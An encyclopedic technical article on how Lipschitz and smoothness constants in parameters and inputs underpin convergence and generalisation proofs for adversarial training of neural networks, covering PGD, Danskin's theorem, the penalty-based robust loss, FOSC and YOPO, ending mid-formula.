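# Lipschitz smoothness in parameters and inputs as an assumption in robustness theory for neural networks

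## Lipschitz functions, smooth losses and adversarial training

Lipschitz smoothness limits how abruptly a function's slope can change. In the theory of adversarial robustness, which studies how classifiers behave when someone tampers with their inputs, the function is a neural network's loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. The loss is written $f(\theta, x)$, where $\theta$ is the parameters that training adjusts and $x$ is the input, such as an image. The correct label is fixed, so the notation omits it. The gradient of the loss with respect to either argument is the vector of partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Many theorems assume that both gradients change at a bounded rate when either the parameters or the input change. This assumption is used in proofs that adversarial training converges and that robustness carries over to new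 data, and in some computed guarantees for individual inputs, although many networks in everyday use violate it.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as a natural one and that the network nevertheless misclassifies. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the defence against such inputs as an optimisation problem. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the data. In their version an adversary first adds to each input a perturbation $\delta$, whose size in some chosen norm may not exceed a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, and training then minimises the damage:

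$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} f(\theta, x+\delta)\Big].$$

The adversarial loss is the value of the inner maximum, and the clean loss is $f(\theta, x)$. Inner maximisation is the search for that maximum at fixed parameters, and adversarial training is the attempt to solve the whole problem. The usual norm for images is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single coordinate, and the common alternative is the Euclidean norm $\ell_2$.

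For a neural network the inner maximum has no formula, so practitioners approximate it with an attack. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, from $x$ to $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f(\theta, x))$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard choice, takes many smaller ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x f(\theta, x^t))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size of the attack and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step has left it. (The name notwithstanding, the attack climbs the loss.) Training then computes the parameter gradient at the perturbed input as if that input were ordinary data. With this recipe Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR10 data set, in both cases against the strongest attacks they tried. Adversarial training is still the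 de facto approach, according to Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst input. The loss may have many local maxima as a function of $x$, and Mądry and colleagues found many that were widely separated. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD usually does well, but they concede that an isolated and much higher maximum could still exist. A proof has to rule out such maxima, which requires some limit on how sharply $f$ can bend.

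### Lipschitz continuity, smoothness and strong concavity

A function $g$ is Lipschitz continuous if some number $L$ satisfies

$$\|g(a) - g(b)\| \le L\,\|a-b\| \quad\text{for all } a, b.$$

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a number $L$ such that $\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\|x - y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. The smallest such $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, recall Rademacher's theorem that a Lipschitz function is differentiable at almost every point. Its Lipschitz constant is then the supremum of the derivative's norm over those points.

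A function is smooth if it is differentiable and its gradient is Lipschitz continuous, and the Lipschitz constant of the gradient is its smoothness constant. (Elsewhere in mathematics, "smooth" often means infinitely differentiable.) The absolute value is Lipschitz with constant 1, since $\big||a|-|b|\big| \le |a-b|$, but its kink at zero prevents it from being smooth. For any $t > 0$, its slope is $-1$ at $-t$ and $+1$ at $t$, so the gradient changes by 2 over a distance of $2t$, and the ratio $1/t$ grows without bound as $t$ shrinks. Conversely, the parabola $x^2$ is smooth with constant 2 but is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because its slope is unbounded. The absolute value is relevant to neural networks because $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ is a network of two ReLU units, and ReLU networks in general are not smooth.

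For a function with second derivatives, curvature gives an equivalent picture. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure how strongly the function curves up (positive) or down (negative) along particular directions. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove that every Hessian eigenvalue of a function with smoothness constant $L$ lies between $-L$ and $L$. Strong concavity is a one-sided and more demanding condition. A differentiable function $g$ is $\lambda$-strongly concave, for some $\lambda > 0$, if

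$$g(b) \le g(a) + \langle \nabla g(a),\, b-a\rangle - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|b-a\|^2 \quad\text{for all } a, b,$$

so that every eigenvalue is at most $-\lambda$. Such a function has a single maximum. If it is also smooth with constant $L$, gradient ascent with step size $1/L$ shrinks the squared distance to that maximum by a factor of at least $1-\lambda/L$ per step; with $L = 10\lambda$, 44 steps leave less than 1% of it. An inner maximisation with this shape would be easy, and provably so. The loss of a network, as a function of its input, seldom has it.

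All these constants may be global, valid for every pair of points, or local, valid within some region. The function $\theta^4$ has second derivative $12\theta^2$, which is unbounded, so it has no global smoothness constant, but the constant 12 works on the interval from $-1$ to $1$. More generally, as *Adaptive control mechanisms in gradient descent algorithms* (2025) points out, any function with a continuous Hessian has a smoothness constant on each closed ball, given by the largest norm of the Hessian there. The distinction matters in practice because the self-attention layers at the core of language models are Lipschitz only locally, with bounds that grow with the size of the input, according to the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* by Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026).

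A local smoothness constant is often enough. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) note in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that gradient descent needs smoothness only on the set of parameters whose loss is no higher than at the start, provided that this set is bounded. The parameters stay in this set if every step lowers the loss.

### The assumption with four constants

The loss has two arguments and therefore two gradients, and each gradient can change because either argument has moved. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, accordingly wrote down four inequalities, their Assumption B. With $x$ for the input they read

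$$\begin{aligned}
\|\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x) - \nabla_\theta f(\theta',x)\|_* &\le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|, &
\|\nabla_x f(\theta,x) - \nabla_x f(\theta,x')\|_* &\le L_{xx}\,\|x-x'\|,\\
\|\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x) - \nabla_\theta f(\theta,x')\|_* &\le L_{\theta x}\,\|x-x'\|, &
\|\nabla_x f(\theta,x) - \nabla_x f(\theta',x)\|_* &\le L_{x\theta}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.
\end{aligned}$$

The first index shows which variable the gradient is taken with respect to, and the second shows which variable changes. $L_{\theta\theta}$ bounds how fast the training gradient changes as the parameters change with the input fixed, and is the usual smoothness constant in optimisation theory. $L_{xx}$ bounds how fast the attacker's gradient changes as the input changes with the parameters fixed, which also bounds the error of a linear approximation to the loss around $x$. $L_{\theta x}$ bounds how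 much the training gradient can change when the adversary replaces one input with another. $L_{x\theta}$ bounds how much the attacker's gradient can change after a parameter update, and so how quickly adversarial examples computed for earlier parameters become outdated.

If $f$ has continuous second derivatives, the two matrices of mixed derivatives are transposes of each other and the smallest valid mixed constants are equal. Assumption B lists these constants separately because it does not assume that second derivatives exist. Kanai and colleagues start from only two of the four constants, $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$, together with a Lipschitz constant for $f$ as a function of $\theta$. They take these assumptions from *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020).

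The star marks the dual norm, $\|v\|_* = \max_{\|u\|\le 1}\langle v,u\rangle$, the largest inner product of $v$ with a vector of norm at most one. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values. For an input with $d$ coordinates, $\|v\|_1 \le \sqrt d\,\|v\|_2$ and $\|v\|_2 \le \sqrt d\,\|v\|_\infty$, so $L_{xx}$ measured for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can be up to $d$ times its Euclidean value, where $d$ is 3,072 for a CIFAR10 image. Anyone who combines a Euclidean constant from one paper with an $\ell_\infty$ budget from another has to account for this factor.

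### The descent lemma and the step-size limit

Proofs about optimisation use smoothness mainly through one inequality, the descent lemma. Fix $x$ and let the parameters move from $\theta$ to $\theta + d$. The change in the loss is the integral of its slope along the way:

$$f(\theta+d,x) - f(\theta,x) = \int_0^1 \langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta+td,x),\, d\rangle\, dt.$$

Subtract from both sides the change $\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x), d\rangle$ that a straight-line extrapolation would predict. What remains under the integral is the inner product of $d$ with the change in the gradient between $\theta$ and $\theta + td$. By the first inequality of Assumption B that change has norm at most $L_{\theta\theta}\,t\,\|d\|$, so the inner product is at most $L_{\theta\theta}\,t\,\|d\|^2$. Since $t$ integrates to one half,

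$$f(\theta+d,x) \le f(\theta,x) + \langle \nabla_\theta f(\theta,x),\, d\rangle + \frac{L_{\theta\theta}}{2}\|d\|^2 .$$

A smooth loss can rise above its tangent plane no faster than a parabola of known curvature. Garrigos and Gower prove this for the Euclidean norm, and *TUON* (2026), a paper on an optimiser for language models, gives the version for a general norm and its dual.

Now take a gradient step of size $\eta$ in the Euclidean norm, that is $d = -\eta\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x)$:

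$$f(\theta+d,x) \le f(\theta,x) - \eta\Big(1-\frac{\eta L_{\theta\theta}}{2}\Big)\|\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x)\|^2 .$$

The lemma guarantees a decrease exactly when $\eta < 2/L_{\theta\theta}$. The guaranteed decrease is largest at $\eta = 1/L_{\theta\theta}$, where it equals $\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2/(2L_{\theta\theta})$. The limit on $\eta$ cannot be raised in general, because on the parabola $\tfrac{L}{2}\theta^2$ each step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta L$, so the iterate alternates between $\theta$ and $-\theta$ at $\eta = 2/L$ and diverges with any larger step.

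When $\nabla_\theta f$ is $L_{\theta\theta}$-Lipschitz in $\theta$, each gradient descent step of size $1/L_{\theta\theta}$ lowers the loss $f$ by at least $\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2/(2L_{\theta\theta})$. If the loss starts $\Delta$ above its lowest possible value, it cannot fall by more than $\Delta$ over $T$ steps, so at least one step started from a point with $\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2 \le 2L_{\theta\theta}\Delta/T$. This holds whether or not the loss is convex. For non-convex losses, most convergence theorems guarantee only an approach to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The argument fails without smoothness. For example, gradient descent on $|\theta|$ with step size $\eta$, started at $\eta/2$, alternates between $\eta/2$ and $-\eta/2$, and the gradient has norm 1 at every step.

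The step-size limit is a sufficient condition for steady descent, but training in practice does not always stay within it. Feng and Paudice describe the known "edge of stability" in ordinary training with full gradients, where the largest Hessian eigenvalue rises to the limit of $2/\eta$ and then hovers around it. In their adversarially trained networks, the eigenvalue rose and then fell well below $2/\eta$ when they computed the Hessian with the adversarial examples held fixed. They also prove that, for adversarial logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate robustly, the direction of the parameter vector converges under any constant step size. With large steps, however, the adversarial loss increases infinitely often on some data sets.

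The lemma also holds for the input, in both directions, so the loss at $x+\delta$ differs from $f(\theta,x) + \langle\nabla_x f(\theta,x),\delta\rangle$ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}L_{xx}\|\delta\|^2$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the linear term is at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x f(\theta,x)\|_1$, and the fast gradient sign step attains this maximum. The adversarial loss therefore lies within $\tfrac{1}{2}L_{xx}\varepsilon^2$ of $f(\theta,x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla_x f(\theta,x)\|_1$, with $L_{xx}$ measured in the matching norms. A single gradient thus bounds the worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations from above and below, but the bounds are tight only if $L_{xx}\varepsilon^2$ is small and are too loose to be useful if it is large.

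### A worked example

The function $f(\theta,x) = \log(1+\exp(\theta x))$, with $\theta$ and $x$ single numbers, is the loss of logistic regression on one example. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* contains a sketch of it at $x = 1$. Put $u = \theta x$ and $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The first derivatives are $x\sigma$ with respect to $\theta$ and $\theta\sigma$ with respect to $x$, and the second derivatives are

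$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta^2} = x^2\sigma(1-\sigma), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x^2} = \theta^2\sigma(1-\sigma), \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial x} = \sigma + u\,\sigma(1-\sigma).$$

The product $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ peaks at $1/4$, when $u = 0$, so $L_{\theta\theta}$ is at most $x^2/4$ and $L_{xx}$ is at most $\theta^2/4$. The mixed derivative depends on $u$ alone. It is the derivative of $u\sigma(u)$, the activation function called swish or SiLU. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, finds that this derivative has a maximum of 1.0998 at $u \approx 2.3994$, and *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a minimum of about $-0.1$ at $u \approx -2.4$. Both mixed constants are therefore about 1.1.

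At $x = 1$ this makes $L_{\theta\theta} = 0.25$, and gradient descent on the clean loss may use any step size below 8. At $x = 10$ the constant is 25, and the step size must be below 0.08. Adversarial perturbations also increase the constant, because the inequality must hold at every input the adversary can reach. The sketch in the 2020 paper uses budgets of 0.6 and 1.2 around $x = 1$, so inputs reach 1.6 and 2.2, and $L_{\theta\theta}$ rises to 0.64 and 1.21. The same sketch keeps $\theta$ between $-2$ and $2$, so $L_{xx}$ is at most 1.

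Assumption B, however, requires one set of constants for all parameters and inputs, and both $x^2/4$ and $\theta^2/4$ are unbounded. $L_{\theta\theta}$ is therefore finite only if the inputs are bounded, and $L_{xx}$ only if the parameters are. Pixel inputs are bounded because pixels have a fixed range, but training can make the parameters grow. In the separable problem that Feng and Paudice study, the norm of the parameter vector grows at least logarithmically with the number of steps, and the bound on $L_{xx}$ grows with the square of that norm.

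The figure of 1.1 is specific to one dimension. When $\theta$ and $x$ are vectors and $u$ is their inner product, the mixed derivative is the matrix $\sigma I + \sigma(1-\sigma)\,x\theta^\top$. If $x$ and $\theta$ are perpendicular and each has length 10, then $u = 0$ and the norm of the matrix is about 25.

The worst case in these bounds can be far from typical. The factor $1/4$ applies when the model gives a label a probability of $1/2$. In *Glocal Smoothness*, Fox, Mishkin and colleagues (2025) observe that once logistic regression assigns every training label a probability above 0.99, the factor drops to about $1/100$, and a method that searches for a good step size can take steps 25 times longer than the global constant permits.

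### Where the theorems use it

Convergence results are the most direct application of these constants. Sinha and colleagues use all four to show that stochastic gradient descent approaches a stationary point of a modified adversarial problem, in which a penalty on the size of the perturbation replaces a hard limit. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* analyzes the version with the hard limit, using a step size proportional to $1/L_{\theta\theta}$. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) extends this line of analysis to several agents that train together.

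Generalisation results bound the gap between the adversarial loss on the training data and on unseen data. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) and *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) both adopt the smoothness conditions used in the convergence literature. The 2025 paper restricts step sizes to at most $1/L_{\theta\theta}$ and describes its conditions as mild on the grounds that they hold for most convex models. For logistic regression, which is convex, they hold only if the inputs are bounded, and deep networks are not convex.

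A certificate is a computed, provable bound on the damage that perturbations up to a given size can do to one trained network. The simplest kind needs only Lipschitz continuity. If the score of the predicted class exceeds the runner-up's by a margin $m$, and the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $K$ in the Euclidean norm, then no perturbation shorter than $m/(\sqrt2\,K)$ changes the prediction, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan show in their survey. With a margin of 2 and a constant of 10, the certified radius is about 0.14. Because $K$ is the steepest slope anywhere, this radius is pessimistic wherever the network is flatter. If the network is also smooth in its input, a certificate can instead use the slope at the given input and a bound on how much that slope can change nearby.

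## How smoothness makes adversarial training provably converge

The descent lemma guarantees that gradient descent makes steady progress on a smooth loss. Adversarial training instead minimizes the largest loss over a set of inputs, and a maximum of smooth functions need not be smooth. For example, $|\theta|$ is the maximum of $\theta$ and $-\theta$, but it is not differentiable at 0. A convergence proof therefore has to show that the gradient computed at the attacked input is a gradient of this maximum, and that it changes at a bounded rate as the parameters move.

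### Danskin's theorem

Let $B$ be a closed and bounded set of allowed inputs, and let $\phi(\theta) = \max_{x\in B} f(\theta,x)$. Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues use to justify adversarial training, assumes that $f$ is differentiable in $\theta$ and that $\nabla_\theta f$ is continuous in both arguments together. Then $\phi$ has a slope in every direction $h$, namely

$$\phi'(\theta;h) = \max_{x^*}\,\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x^*),\,h\rangle,$$

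where $x^*$ ranges over all inputs in $B$ that attain the maximum. If there is only one such input, $\phi$ is differentiable at $\theta$ and $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta,x^*)$. The worst input moves when $\theta$ moves, but to first order this movement adds nothing, because at a maximum no small allowed move gains anything to first order. Training code may therefore treat the adversarial example as a constant and need not differentiate through the attack.

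When several inputs tie for the highest loss, moving along the negative gradient at one of them may not reduce the adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues deduced from the theorem that it always does if the gradient is not zero. Their proof shows that the adversarial loss rises along the positive gradient. If the adversarial loss were differentiable, it would therefore fall in the opposite direction, but the maximum of several functions can rise in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which a step along the negative gradient increases the adversarial loss whatever the learning rate.

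A two-parameter example shows how a gradient step computed at one worst-case input can raise the maximum loss. Suppose the adversary can choose between two inputs, with losses $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2 - 2\theta_1$. Both losses are zero at the origin. The gradient at the first input is $(1,0)$, and a step along $(-1,0)$ lowers the first loss but raises the second at twice the rate, so the maximum rises however small the step. A step along $(-1,-3)$ lowers both losses.

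Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two other gaps. Their ReLU networks are not continuously differentiable, and PGD finds local maxima, which need not be global. To address the second, they proposed applying the theorem to a smaller set of inputs on which the local maximum is global. The argument then supports progress against the adversarial example that the attack found, but it does not establish how the loss changes elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

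If the worst input is unique, the corollary holds and the gradient of $\phi$ exists. Strong concavity in $x$ would make it unique.

### A penalty in place of the budget

Sinha and colleagues obtain the concavity by changing the adversary's problem. Their adversary may move an input $x_0$ as far as it likes but pays for the distance, at a price set by a penalty $\gamma$:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0) = \sup_x\Big\{f(\theta,x) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|x-x_0\|_2^2\Big\}.$$

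We call this quantity the robust loss to distinguish it from the adversarial loss under a hard budget. A large $\gamma$ keeps the adversary's perturbations small. Their theory covers any cost that is strongly convex with constant 1, the simplest being half the squared Euclidean distance. In their experiments they omit the factor of one half, which doubles the curvature of the cost, so the condition $\gamma > L_{xx}$ derived below becomes $2\gamma > L_{xx}$.

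The penalty can be interpreted in terms of data distributions. The average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the data equals the largest value, over all distributions $P$, of the expected loss under $P$ minus $\gamma$ times the Wasserstein distance from $P$ to the data. This distance is the least average transport cost of turning one distribution into the other. The size of the perturbations cannot be set in advance in this formulation. One chooses $\gamma$, trains, and then measures how far the worst inputs have moved on average.

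The gain is curvature. By the descent lemma applied to the input, the loss rises above its tangent plane at $x$ by at most $\tfrac12 L_{xx}\|x'-x\|^2$. The penalty is an exact parabola and rises above its own tangent plane by $\tfrac12\gamma\|x'-x\|^2$. Writing $h(\theta,x)$ for the penalised objective in braces, and subtracting, one gets

$$h(\theta,x') \le h(\theta,x) + \langle\nabla_x h(\theta,x),\,x'-x\rangle - \frac{\gamma-L_{xx}}{2}\|x'-x\|^2.$$

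If $\gamma > L_{xx}$, the penalized loss is strongly concave in $x$ with constant $\lambda = \gamma - L_{xx}$. This holds even if the loss curves upwards in $x$ as much as $L_{xx}$ allows, because the penalty curves downwards more.

This condition limits the size of the perturbation. At the worst input the gradient of $h$ vanishes, so $x^*-x_0 = \nabla_x f(\theta,x^*)/\gamma$, and the perturbation is always shorter than $\|\nabla_x f(\theta,x^*)\|/L_{xx}$. For example, if $L_{xx}=3$ and the gradient has length 1, $\gamma = 5$ produces a perturbation of length 0.2, and any penalty that satisfies the condition produces one shorter than 1/3.

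### Why the robust loss is smooth

Concavity settles that the gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ exists. For gradient descent this gradient must also be Lipschitz in $\theta$, and that depends on how fast the worst input moves. Take two parameter vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with worst inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Because $x_2$ maximises the strongly concave function $h(\theta_2,\cdot)$,

$$h(\theta_2,x_1) \le h(\theta_2,x_2) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x_1-x_2\|^2,$$

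and strong concavity seen from $x_1$ gives

$$h(\theta_2,x_2) \le h(\theta_2,x_1) + \langle\nabla_x h(\theta_2,x_1),\,x_2-x_1\rangle - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|x_1-x_2\|^2.$$

Add the two inequalities and cancel the values of $h$:

$$\lambda\|x_1-x_2\|^2 \le \langle\nabla_x h(\theta_2,x_1),\,x_2-x_1\rangle.$$

Now use the fact that $x_1$ is the best attack at $\theta_1$. No move away from it gains anything to first order, so $\langle\nabla_x h(\theta_1,x_1),\,x_2-x_1\rangle \le 0$, and subtracting this from the right-hand side can only increase it. The penalty does not depend on $\theta$ and drops out of the difference:

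$$\lambda\|x_1-x_2\|^2 \le \langle\nabla_x f(\theta_2,x_1)-\nabla_x f(\theta_1,x_1),\,x_2-x_1\rangle \le L_{x\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|\,\|x_1-x_2\|.$$

Division by $\lambda\|x_1-x_2\|$ yields the bound on the movement,

$$\|x_1-x_2\| \le \frac{L_{x\theta}}{\gamma-L_{xx}}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|.$$

The rest is the triangle inequality. By Danskin's theorem the gradient of the robust loss is $\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x^*(\theta))$. When the parameters go from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, this gradient changes by at most $L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$ because the parameters have moved, and by at most $L_{\theta x}\|x_1-x_2\|$ because the worst input has moved with them. The robust loss is therefore smooth, with constant

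$$L_\phi = L_{\theta\theta} + \frac{L_{\theta x}\,L_{x\theta}}{\gamma-L_{xx}}.$$

The constant $L_{xx}$ determines the smallest usable penalty. $L_{x\theta}$ limits how fast the worst-case input moves as the parameters change, and $L_{\theta x}$ limits how much that movement changes the training gradient. $L_{\theta\theta}$ limits how much the gradient changes with the parameters when the input is fixed.

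The formula cannot be improved in general. The function $f(\theta,x) = \tfrac12\theta^2 + 2\theta x + \tfrac32x^2$, with scalar $\theta$ and $x$, has $L_{\theta\theta}=1$, both mixed constants equal to 2, and $L_{xx}=3$. With $x_0=0$, the worst input is $2\theta/(\gamma-3)$ and the robust loss is $\tfrac12\big(1+\tfrac{4}{\gamma-3}\big)\theta^2$, whose second derivative is exactly $L_\phi$. This derivative is 3 at $\gamma = 5$ and 41 at $\gamma = 3.1$. For any $\gamma$ below 3, the adversary can push the penalised objective to infinity.

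The penalty also affects the number of ascent steps and the largest step size, as the table below shows using the same four constants. The ascent steps column gives the number of gradient ascent steps that guarantee a squared distance to the worst input below 1% of its initial value. The largest step size is the limit $2/L_\phi$ from the descent lemma.

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Concavity $\gamma-L_{xx}$ | Movement of the worst input per unit of $\theta$ | Robust constant $L_\phi$ | Largest step size | Ascent steps |
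|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.29 | 1.57 | 1.27 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 17 |
| 3.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 41 | 0.049 | 279 |

A stronger adversary makes the attack slower to compute and requires smaller training steps. The time needed to compute the attack and the number of training steps both grow without bound as $\gamma$ approaches $L_{xx}$.

### The convergence theorem

Sinha and colleagues analyse the following algorithm. At step $t$, draw one input from the data, run gradient ascent on its penalised objective until the value is within $\tau$ of the maximum, and call the result $\hat x^t$. Then update $\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\nabla_\theta f(\theta^t,\hat x^t)$. Let $F$ be the average robust loss over the data, $\Delta$ the amount by which $F$ at the start exceeds its lowest possible value, and $\sigma^2$ a bound on the variance of the gradients from one draw to another. With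 the constant step size $\eta = \sqrt{2\Delta/(L_\phi\sigma^2T)}$, and $T$ large enough that $\eta\le 1/L_\phi$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2 \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta}{T}} \;+\; \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\tau}{\gamma-L_{xx}}.$$

The proof is the descent lemma with noise. It is shortest if $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradients that training really uses, those at $\hat x^t$. Let $m$ be the mean of these gradients at the current parameters and $b = m-\nabla F$ their bias, which arises because the attack is inexact. The lemma bounds the expected change in $F$ by $-\eta\langle\nabla F,m\rangle + \tfrac12L_\phi\eta^2(\|m\|^2+\sigma^2)$. Since $\eta\le1/L_\phi$, completing the square gives at most

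$$-\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla F\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{2}\|b\|^2 + \frac{L_\phi\eta^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Since $F$ can fall by at most $\Delta$ over $T$ steps, summing over the steps bounds the average of $\|\nabla F\|^2$ by $2\Delta/(\eta T) + L_\phi\eta\sigma^2$ plus the largest $\|b\|^2$. The chosen step size makes the first two terms equal, and their sum is the term with the square root. If an input's penalised value is within $\tau$ of the maximum, $\lambda$-strong concavity implies that the input lies within a squared distance $2\tau/\lambda$ of the maximiser. The resulting error in the training gradient is at most $L_{\theta x}$ times the distance, so the bias satisfies $\|b\|^2\le 2L_{\theta x}^2\tau/\lambda$.

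The rate of $1/\sqrt T$ is the usual one for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss, so training for this kind of robustness does not worsen the exponent. The rate is still slow, because the bound is on the squared gradient, and halving the gradient takes sixteen times as many steps. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $L_\phi$, so in the example above $\gamma=3.1$ needs almost fourteen times as many steps as $\gamma=5$.

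The term with $\tau$ is an error floor that further training cannot remove, because an attack that always stops before reaching the exact maximum gives gradients that are always slightly wrong. In the example, the floor is $4\tau$ at $\gamma=5$ and $80\tau$ at $\gamma=3.1$, so the smaller penalty, which makes the attack harder to compute, also requires a more exact attack. The guarantee concerns stationary points of the penalised objective $F$, which may be poor local solutions. The theorem does not bound the gradient of the adversarial loss under a fixed budget, which is the loss most practitioners try to minimise.

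### Keeping the hard budget

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proved a similar theorem for the hard $\ell_\infty$ budget. They began with a measure of how well an attack has solved the inner maximisation. The size of the gradient will not serve, because the best attack often lies on the boundary of the budget, where the gradient is not zero. Their First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC) is instead the largest gain that a linear approximation predicts for any further move within the budget:

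$$c(x) = \max_{\|x'-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\langle x'-x,\,\nabla_xf(\theta,x)\rangle = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xf(\theta,x)\|_1 - \langle x-x_0,\,\nabla_xf(\theta,x)\rangle.$$

The second form follows because the best $x'$ moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. FOSC is never negative, and it is zero if the gradient vanishes or if every coordinate with a non-zero gradient has already moved by the full $\varepsilon$ in the right direction. It requires one gradient, which the attack computes anyway.

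A concave loss lies below its tangent plane, so the adversarial loss can exceed $f(\theta,x)$ by at most the FOSC value $c(x)$. Without concavity, a value of zero shows only that the attack cannot improve the loss to first order. The value is zero even at a poor local maximum or in a flat region where the attack has made no progress.

Their theorem rests on three assumptions. The loss satisfies the Lipschitz conditions for $L_{\theta\theta}$, $L_{\theta x}$ and $L_{x\theta}$ in the Euclidean norm; it is strongly concave in $x$ with constant $\mu$ everywhere inside the budget around each training input; and the stochastic gradients have variance at most $\sigma^2$. If every attack reaches a FOSC of at most $\tau$, then with a step size of $\sqrt{\Delta/(L\sigma^2T)}$ and $T\ge L\Delta/\sigma^2$,

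$$\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(\theta^t)\|^2 \le 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}} + \frac{2L_{\theta x}^2\,\tau}{\mu}, \qquad L = L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta x}L_{x\theta}}{\mu},$$

where $\Phi$ is the average adversarial loss on the training set and $\Delta$ its excess at the start. The proof follows the one for the penalty almost line by line. It still works at the edge of the budget, because there too no allowed move away from a maximiser gains anything to first order. What has disappeared is $L_{xx}$. Its job was to show how large a penalty makes the inner problem concave, and here the concavity is an assumption.

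Wang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and sorted the test attacks by FOSC. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC approached zero, so FOSC tracks attack strength in practice. FOSC was also lower early in training than later, which they took as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong attacks then. Since FOSC scales with the gradient, small gradients in a barely trained network could produce the same pattern. However, final robustness improved when they used the one-step fast gradient sign method instead of PGD for the first 20 epochs.

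This led them to dynamic training, a schedule that stops each attack once its FOSC falls below a threshold and lowers that threshold to zero during training. A wide residual network trained this way kept 48.7% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% under the method of Mądry and colleagues. Against a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner, accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%, and clean accuracy dropped from 87.3% to 85.0%. The theorem does not explain the improvement, because its floor grows with $\tau$ and weak attacks early in training can therefore only make the bound worse.

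### An extension from optimal control

PGD takes a lot of compute because every attack step needs a backward pass through the whole network. YOPO (You Only Propagate Once) avoids most of this computation by treating the network as a control system in which each layer is one time step. The adversary acts only on the starting state, so its influence enters through the first layer. YOPO makes a full backward pass, freezes the gradient at the first layer's output, and takes $n$ attack steps that recompute only the first layer's part of the gradient. It repeats this $m$ times before each parameter update.

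Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, gave the first convergence proof for this method. They assume all four smoothness constants, Lipschitz layers, and the same strong concavity inside the budget. Their bound on the average squared gradient has the same term in $1/\sqrt T$ as that of Wang and colleagues, and in place of $\tau$ a floor with two parts:

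$$\frac{5L_{\theta x}^2}{\mu}\left(D\,L_{xx}^2\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L_{xx}}\Big)^{mn+1} + \frac{2C^2}{L_{xx}}\Big(\frac2\mu+\frac1{2L_{xx}}\Big)(n-1)^2\right),$$

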